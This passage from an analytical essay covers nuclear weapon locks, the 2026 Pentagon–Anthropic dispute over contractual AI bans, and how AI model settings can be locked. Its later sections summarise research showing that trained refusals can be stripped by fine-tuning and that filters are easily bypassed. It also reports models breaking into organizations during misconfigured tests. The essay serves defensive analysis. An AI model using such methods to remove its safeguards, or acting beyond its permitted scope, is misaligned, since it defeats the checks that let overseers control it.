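One usual remedy is to give the codes to spare holders. Nobody wants a single spare holder to be able to unlock the force alone, so designers split the code. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* imagines a British rule under which, if the Prime Minister is assassinated, any two cabinet ministers can arm a weapon, or any three generals, or one minister with two generals. The mathematics is simple geometry:

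- The unlock code is a point on a fixed vertical axis. The designer draws a random line through that point and gives each minister a different point on the line. One point does not reveal where the line goes, but two points fix the line and show where it meets the axis.
- The designer then places the line in a random plane and gives each general a point on the plane. Any three points that are not in a straight line fix the plane, so three generals can find the code. A minister's point is also on the plane, so a minister can take the place of one general.

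This makes the code much harder to lose. With three ministers and five generals, 43 groups are just large enough to unlock the weapon: three pairs of ministers, ten trios of generals, and 30 combinations of a minister with two generals. An enemy would have to kill at least six of the eight to leave nobody able to act. But any of these groups could also agree to unlock the weapon without authority. The design also needs succession rules so that a deputy who inherits a dead commander's share doesn't end up holding two.

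When more people hold the codes, there are also more chances for careless handling. Time reported that in 1993 a custodian aboard an American airborne command post mishandled the unlock-code book, and unauthorized people had access to it. The aircraft carried the book so that the codes would survive an attack on the ground.

The other remedy is predelegation, giving commanders the codes in advance as well as the authority to use the weapons. They can then carry out a genuine order almost as reliably as if there were no lock, but the lock no longer restrains them. How much protection remains depends on how far down the codes go. If only a general commanding a whole theatre has them, the lock still stops his crews and anyone who steals a bomb, but if each battery commander has them, it stops little more than thieves. Gower describes how, before Britain's submarines took over the strategic role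 in 1968, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command could authorize nuclear use as a last resort.

### Is the lock worth having?

A small calculation shows what is at stake. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose unauthorized use occurs in one crisis in 10,000 under rules alone, and in one in 100,000 with a lock. Suppose also that a genuine order to fire comes in one crisis in 1,000, and that the lock blocks 2 per cent of these orders because the code fails to arrive or the mechanism jams.

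In 100,000 such crises, the rules alone would allow ten unauthorized uses and the lock would allow one, so the lock would prevent nine. A genuine order would come in 100 of the crises, and the lock would block two of those orders. The lock is therefore worth having unless a blocked order is more than 4.5 times as bad as an unauthorized use.

Suppose next that headquarters releases the codes early in some share of crises, independently of what happens afterwards. If it does so in half of them, the lock prevents 4.5 unauthorized uses and blocks one genuine order. Both numbers are halved, so the ratio is still 4.5. If headquarters releases the codes in every crisis, the lock's owner could truthfully say that it had never delayed an order, but it would not have prevented any unauthorized use either.

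Real headquarters would release codes in the worst crises, when genuine orders are most likely, rather than at random. Suppose they do so in the worst tenth of crises, and 90 of the 100 genuine orders come then. The lock would block only 0.2 genuine orders. If half of the danger of unauthorized use also fell in that tenth, the lock would still prevent 4.5 unauthorized uses, a very good trade-off. But crews are probably most frightened in the same crises that bring genuine orders. If 90 per cent of the danger fell in that tenth, the lock would prevent only 0.9 unauthorized uses.

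The answer also changes a great deal with the starting numbers:

| Assumption | Unauthorized uses prevented | Genuine orders blocked | Lock is worth having unless a blocked order is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9 | 2 | 4.5 times as bad |
| Codes released early in half of crises | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 times as bad |
| Genuine order in 1 crisis in 100 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 times as bad |
| Lock blocks 0.2% of orders | 9 | 0.2 | 45 times as bad |

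Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. There is no known case of unauthorized nuclear use, but, as with the shortcut at Malmstrom, it is hard to estimate a rate from a clean record over a few crises. Engineers can study accidents in a laboratory, but even for those, the Stanford study *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident* concludes that no one can reliably estimate the probability of a serious one.

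The share of orders that a lock would block is no easier to estimate. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force, but that was in peacetime, when nobody was attacking the links. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* warns that the testing methods in the command's own instruction may overstate how reliable the system would be in war.

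Outsiders know even less about how often headquarters would release codes early. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) wrote emergency procedures with chapters on requests for selective release and on nuclear execution messages, but the government blanked out almost all of both before making the document public.

Better data would not settle how bad a blocked order is. People who think the certainty of retaliation prevents attacks will rate the harm as high, because an enemy who learned that the lock might block an order to retaliate could be tempted to strike. The harm will seem low to those who think retaliation after the government is dead would only kill more people, and they may accept a lock that blocks far more than two orders in a hundred.

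## Written limits on military AI and the dispute over who may lift them

Most of today's limits on military AI are written rules. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomous weapons, Congress has adopted a policy on AI and nuclear weapons, and some suppliers have put limits in their contracts. In 2026 one such contract led to a public dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The dispute is a useful test of what happens when a military customer wants such a limit removed.

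### The Pentagon's rules for itself

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Department reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

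Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot's automatic mode is meant for attacks like these.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". This is a weak planned crisis mode. It names a person and a trigger, but a department at war could describe almost any new weapon as urgently needed. The clause also sets no end date, so a weapon that entered service under a waiver could remain in service after the war. The waiver also comes from inside the department that wants the weapon, much as the order to rewire the launch system at Malmstrom came from the command that wanted the missiles.

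The directive requires designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms in the hardware and software. The Pentagon generally uses "anti-tamper" for measures that stop an enemy from studying or altering captured equipment, so a designer could meet the requirement without adding a lock that withholds anything from the unit that uses the weapon.

Congress set its own policy for nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, which states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions checking orders from command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. The Deputy Secretary cannot waive an act of Congress, but a statement of policy carries no penalty. This one also leaves open whether it is enough for an officer to approve a computer's recommendation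 within 30 seconds, which is a positive action but may involve little judgment.

### "Any lawful use"

In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memorandum in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

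Under such a provision, a supplier cannot forbid anything that the law allows. The remaining limits are the law and the Department's own policies, and the Department can rewrite or waive those policies. Hegseth's order therefore leaves the Department, which uses the system, in control of many of the safeguards on it.

### Two bans in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms let users analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

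The Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's two bans. While both were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans.

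Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance mainly because he thought the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Surveillance is currently limited partly because no agency has enough staff to read everything it may lawfully collect, but a model could read it all.

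The first objection could disappear if the models improve. The second would get stronger, because a better model would be better at surveillance too.

### The missile question

In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them.

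Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported two versions of Anthropic's answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses.

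Michael later said in a court declaration that, at a negotiating meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which Michael wrote that 15 witnesses were there when Amodei said he would consider an exception.

The accounts may describe different parts of the same conversation. Anthropic may have offered a standing exception for missile defence and also suggested a phone call for unforeseen cases. The draft contracts can show what the company offered in writing, but not what Amodei said in the conversation. Amodei repeated at a meeting in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

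The two versions describe very different safeguards. A phone call means external authorization, with no code sent ahead and perhaps nobody on duty to answer. If an attack left 15 minutes to respond and it took ten to find an executive who could decide, officers would have five minutes for everything else. If the attack had cut the line, they would get no answer. A standing exception is a planned crisis mode, and officers could act on it as soon as the radar showed incoming missiles. The Pentagon's own directive similarly exempts some defensive systems from senior review.

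A standing exception would still need careful drafting, because "similar uses" might include shooting down drones or destroying a launcher before it could fire again. Eisenhower's staff faced this problem in 1958, when their definition of self-defence risked permitting retaliation. A Pentagon official objected to the whole approach, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

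Neither version describes a lock. With missiles in the air, officers could have used Claude without calling anyone, unless the model refused the task. Anthropic could have complained afterwards that the officers had broken the contract.

### From a deadline to a ban

The dispute worsened after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January 2026. According to Albergotti's sources, Anthropic was working for Palantir, a defence software company, during the raid. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and alerted the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern. Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to its tools being used in the operation. The government did not dispute this in court.

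On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

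Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close here". He wanted one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on the bulk collection of data. The existing wording suggests that some law must allow the collection, while the new wording might be satisfied if no law forbids it. Amodei had complained that the law had gaps, so the change could have allowed the practices he worried about.

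### What the California court found

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the two bans as a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. According to the court, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitoring feature that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the feature could not block anything. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon or a contractor had deployed it. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test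 before approving.

If the Pentagon had broken either ban, then, Anthropic would probably not have known.

The government had based its case on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. By August the government had backed away from the claim that the company had secret access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had also denied it a fair hearing. She noted that officials had later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, which made it hard to believe they considered the company a saboteur. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

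### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court wrote that Anthropic's petition raised "novel and difficult questions" but refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A supplier that relies on judges to protect its limits should expect them to be most reluctant to intervene during a war.

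On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the rulings:

| | Law in the California case (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law in the Washington case (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
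| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function and disregarded its reasons. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026) but considered them irrelevant.

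The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. In the passage printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept giving it work. The Pentagon acted only when the company turned down the contract term. It is reasonable to infer from this timing that the refusal led to the Pentagon's action, though Lin had inferred the opposite from Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and from Michael's friendly email.

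The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could in fact enforce its limits. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Pentagon could therefore worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Both can be right, because Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon is already running but does decide what the next model is trained to refuse.

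The government had moved to this second worry during the case. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes a filing in which Anthropic accused Hegseth of abandoning his claim that the company had an "operational veto". According to Anthropic, he now feared that the company would secretly train limits into a future model and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them.

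Tests could miss a hidden refusal. If it affected one request in 10,000, testers who tried 10,000 random requests would still have about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it. But any supplier's model could contain such a refusal, by accident or on purpose, and Anthropic had announced its two limits openly. The best-documented refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the record contained no sign of malice.

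Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

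On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its main argument was that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, replying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the second law stands.

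### Why the Pentagon wants the last word

Voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces through officers and officials he can dismiss. If a supplier could forbid a lawful operation, its unelected executives would be making military decisions without being answerable for the result. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, makes the practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

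Uncertainty about whether the contract allows an operation could lead to deaths even if the supplier never refused anything. An unsure officer may wait for a lawyer or leave the best tool unused. The problem would be worse with several suppliers whose bans differed slightly, since one operation might use models from all of them.

The Pentagon also denies that it wants to do what Anthropic fears. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, a contractual ban would add nothing to the law except to let Anthropic also judge what the law means.

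### Why a supplier might refuse

Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of these models, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. Makers of aircraft and ammunition also set limits on how customers should use their products, and an air force that ignored them would put its own crews at risk.

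Parnell's statement also supports Anthropic's case. If the Pentagon does not want to do either of the things the bans cover, the bans barely restrict it. They would matter in a crisis, when someone who had no interest in autonomous weapons in February might want them. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it did not have to choose between his terms and having no AI.

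Knowing where a model fails gives a supplier a strong reason to warn its customer, but a weaker reason to decide for the customer, because the choice also depends on what happens if the weapon goes unused. A commander facing a missile attack might sensibly use an error-prone system if every alternative would let more missiles through. The surveillance ban relies even less on technical knowledge. It is mostly a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, and Anthropic has no special authority on that question. Anthropic's better argument here is that a company may decline to sell something it thinks wrong, and Lin and the Pentagon agreed that the Department could buy elsewhere.

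That freedom makes a supplier's ban easy to get around. Suppose four developers have good enough models, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on the same ban. The chance that all four insist is only about 41 per cent, and the Pentagon needs only one that doesn't. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other suppliers to choose from. A senior official told Albergotti that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to classified use of its model Grok, and that others were close.

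### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published allow the Department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety filters, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

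On paper this ban is weaker than Anthropic's, because the government's rules define what it prohibits. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that passed senior review might therefore satisfy both the directive and the contract. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the ban by rewriting the directive later. But the directive already included the waiver for urgent military need when they signed.

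In practice OpenAI may have kept more control than Anthropic had, because a company that runs its own filters on a cloud service could block a request as it arrives. If the arrangement works as OpenAI described it, OpenAI is closer to having an operational veto than Anthropic, which had none. The Pentagon may have broken with Anthropic and signed with OpenAI because OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes", and so conceded that the Pentagon decides what the models are for.

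In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the business he lost, so his view deserves some skepticism. Still, outsiders cannot inspect filters on a classified system, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would block a general's request during a war.

### Who may hold the key

Anthropic's two bans were procedural rules, and weaker than most, because a usage policy depends on the customer to obey it, notice violations and report them to the supplier. The two-person rule, by contrast, ensures that a witness is present, and a military hierarchy enforces it.

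Anthropic could have strengthened the bans by making them more like a lock, either by training the model to refuse or by requiring a permission that only the company could grant. But then a company would have been able to stop a military crew from using the model. PALs, the locks on American nuclear weapons, avoided this problem because the government, rather than the engineers who built them, kept the codes, so a crew that could not arm a bomb was being held back by its own President.

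The closest nuclear parallel is probably the arrangement with the NATO allies, whose pilots flew with bombs that only Americans could unlock. The allies accepted this as a condition of getting the weapons, but the United States was an allied government that owned the bombs and had agreed the terms with their governments. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal affairs site, that Congress should set the terms for military AI instead of leaving them to a bargain between a defence secretary and a chief executive. Congress could also give the power to lift the limits to some other public body, which would have the legitimacy that a supplier lacks.

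The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for suppliers to build locks into their models than to write limits into contracts. Katsas treated the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude as the manipulation that made the company a supply chain risk. If a developer built a stronger lock into its model and kept the power to lift it, the Pentagon would have a better case for excluding that developer.

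## Whether a model's settings can be locked

Anyone who holds an AI model's files can remove most of the restrictions its developer trained into it. The core of a language model is its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A person with the weights can copy them, run them on another computer or train them further. An armed force that runs a model on its own classified machines may have all of this access, but one that sends requests to a supplier's computers does not.

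A system's settings include its weights, its written instructions, its filters, and the tools and networks it can reach. All of these affect its behaviour, and some are much easier to lock than others.

### Six places to put a restriction

Suppose an air-defence headquarters uses a model to sort radar tracks and recommend targets, and the government wants to prevent it from launching missiles without an officer's approval. The government could put the restriction in any of six places:

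- *Training data.* The developer leaves out material on how to operate the launcher.
- *Trained refusals.* The developer trains the model to refuse requests to launch.
- *Written instructions.* The application gives the model a standing text that forbids launching without approval.
- *Separate filters.* Another program reads the model's output and blocks launch commands.
- *Tool and network permissions.* The model has no account on the launcher's network.
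- *Loading software.* The program that starts the model accepts only approved files.

The times in this table are rough:

| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly | Does the change show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the model on the missing material | Weeks or months to rebuild the model, perhaps hours or days to retrain it | Only if someone tests the model or compares its files with the originals |
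| Trained refusals | Anyone with the weights | Minutes to hours | Only if someone tests or compares |
| Written instructions | Whoever runs the application | Seconds | In the logs, if anyone keeps them |
| Separate filters | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | When a tester sends a forbidden request |
| Tool and network permissions | System administrators | Minutes | In the logs at both ends of the connection |
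| Loading software | Whoever controls the machine | Minutes to hours | If an outside computer checks the machine |

Written instructions are the weakest of these, because anyone who can edit the text can delete them. Trained refusals are a little harder to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid a commercial model's refusals through the supplier's own retraining service. Withholding the weights from customers therefore does not help much if the supplier also sells retraining.

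A filter is a separate program, so it stays in place when someone retrains the model. But the filter's operator can switch it off. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that users can easily find wording that gets past even the filters on closed commercial services.

The layers that are hardest to loosen without permission are also hard to loosen with permission. A headquarters with a valid order to let the model launch could edit the model's instructions at once, but if the model had never learned to operate the launcher, training it might take days. Any owner can also use these methods, including for harmful purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of AI safety techniques, warns that a censor could filter historical events out of a model's training data just as a developer filters out weapons knowledge.

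### Signed settings and attestation

A government can stop a machine from running altered settings by signing the approved ones:

1. The authority collects the approved weights, instructions, filters and permissions, and computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short number that serves as a fingerprint, because changing a single character in the file produces a completely different one.
2. The authority signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the secret one.
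3. Before the model starts, the loading software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the signed list, and stops if anything differs.

If a sergeant deleted a line from the instructions, the system would not start. But he might replace the loading software with a version that skips the check. Attestation deals with this by making the hardware prove to an outside computer what the machine has loaded:

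1. As the machine starts up, each piece of software computes the hash of the next one before running it, and a security chip stores the results. The record ends up covering the loading software, the model and its settings.
2. The outside computer sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip signs that number together with the stored hashes, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The outside computer checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the hashes match the approved list. The random number proves that the answer is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
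5. If everything matches, the outside computer gives the machine something it needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights or a connection to the launcher.

Without the last step, attestation is only an alarm. With it, the sergeant's altered machine would start but could not do the job.

A successful check shows that the approved files are on the machine, but the approved model may still behave badly. The check also cannot detect an unapproved copy running on another computer. An old version of the settings keeps its valid signature after the authority replaces it, so the signed list needs a version number or an expiry date. An expiry date would also suit a planned crisis mode. The government could sign a looser group of settings in advance and have it lapse after 48 hours, as long as the unit cannot turn back the machine's clock.

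Gomes wants governments to combine attestation with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that hide the weights even from the machine's administrator. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem, and none of the measures he lists covers every threat. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, so operators need to verify that a setting is in force.

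### Retraining a model that was built to resist it

Signatures cannot stop someone from copying the weights to an ordinary computer and retraining them there. So researchers have tried to make weights that resist retraining, but the results from 2026 are mostly discouraging.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of these defences to four models whose weights anyone can download. They retrained each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with answers that complied, once at each of three learning rates. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. For one model, at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended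 version's score.

There were exceptions. One defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability, which would have left the attacker with a less useful system. But Zloczower and colleagues point out that every defender is at a disadvantage, because the developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, usually by training against a short simulated attack, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to keep going.

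An attacker can also try many methods and keep the best result. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, 64 harmful examples raised a model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, so size seems to offer no protection.

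Hossain and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining on harmless material weakened refusals. A unit that retrained a model on its own maintenance reports might loosen a safeguard without meaning to. Tamper-resistant training may be more useful against such accidents. When the team limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the data harmful, one carefully tuned defence cut one model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence failed against the full attack.

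### TAR and its re-evaluation

Tamper resistance had looked more promising in 2024, when *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). This method was meant to train a model so that later retraining would not easily restore an ability the developer had removed.

The researchers first used an existing technique to suppress the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then, in each of 750 cycles, they simulated several attacks by retraining copies of the model for 64 steps each, and measured how much of the dangerous knowledge came back. They then adjusted the original model's weights so that the same attacks would recover less. The adjustment also kept the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it had been. For biology, they made resistance to attack count four times as much as preserving ordinary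 behaviour.

When they rewarded the model for making the attacker's predictions wrong, it learned to block the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text worked better, because this held the attacker back through the whole simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They scored the model on multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge, where guessing gets 25 per cent. The last column shows what protection cost the model in other subjects:

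| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Score on other subjects, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR was a large improvement in biology, where the best rival method scored 61.3 per cent after the attacks. It did much less to preserve refusals, since the TAR model still gave harmful answers more than 60 per cent of the time after tampering, against 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that the protection was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in training, including some that adjust only a small number of added weights.

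Later tests showed that the protection was fragile. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and others repeated attacks on TAR and another defence with a different random starting point, training program, schedule or set of data, and these changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model published by its developers and found that TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But the model answered only about 18 per cent of general test questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. When they applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly with one and not at all with the other two.

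### Leaving the dangerous material out

Developers have had more success by preventing the model from learning the material. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Earlier work had removed whole documents, but they removed individual tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. The filtered model did about as well as guessing on two medical exams and was not noticeably worse in other subjects.

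Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, the answers were:

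- 0.10 million tokens after filtering whole documents
- 0.15 million after filtering and a standard method of removing knowledge afterwards
- 0.23 million after filtering individual tokens
- 2.09 million after filtering and suppression during training

Suppression made the attacker's job 20 times longer than filtering whole documents alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But the model had read about 20 billion tokens in its original training, so an owner could undo the protection with roughly one ten-thousandth of that amount. (The suppressed model was still somewhat worse at medical questions after this, so the recovery was not complete.)

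A larger experiment from the previous year gave much higher figures. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what models protected by the best methods applied after training could withstand.

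The two tests measured different things, which may explain why filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one and failed after 0.1 million in the other. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model could answer specific questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi asked how well a smaller model predicted the text of medical articles. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it learns the facts. The term "tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless the developer also states what the attacker was trying to recover.

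Even the stronger result falls short of what a military lock would need. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an armed force with its own computing centre could keep up an attack for months. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

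Filtering is also a poor way to prevent unauthorized strikes, because it removes knowledge that authorized strikes usually need too. A model that has never learned what a tank looks like can't attack tanks, with or without permission, and it may not be able to tell a tank from an ambulance.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use for the weakness they found. A supplier could train a model without the sensitive material and keep that material in a separate database, connected only for trusted users. The lock would then be on the database rather than in the model's weights, and an authorized user could restore the missing ability in seconds. This resembles the early practice of keeping a bomb's nuclear core in a vault.

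### Whether refusals give way under pressure

Commanders bent rules in 1962 because they were short of time and afraid of losing. Researchers have tested whether describing similar pressures to a model in text weakens its trained refusals.

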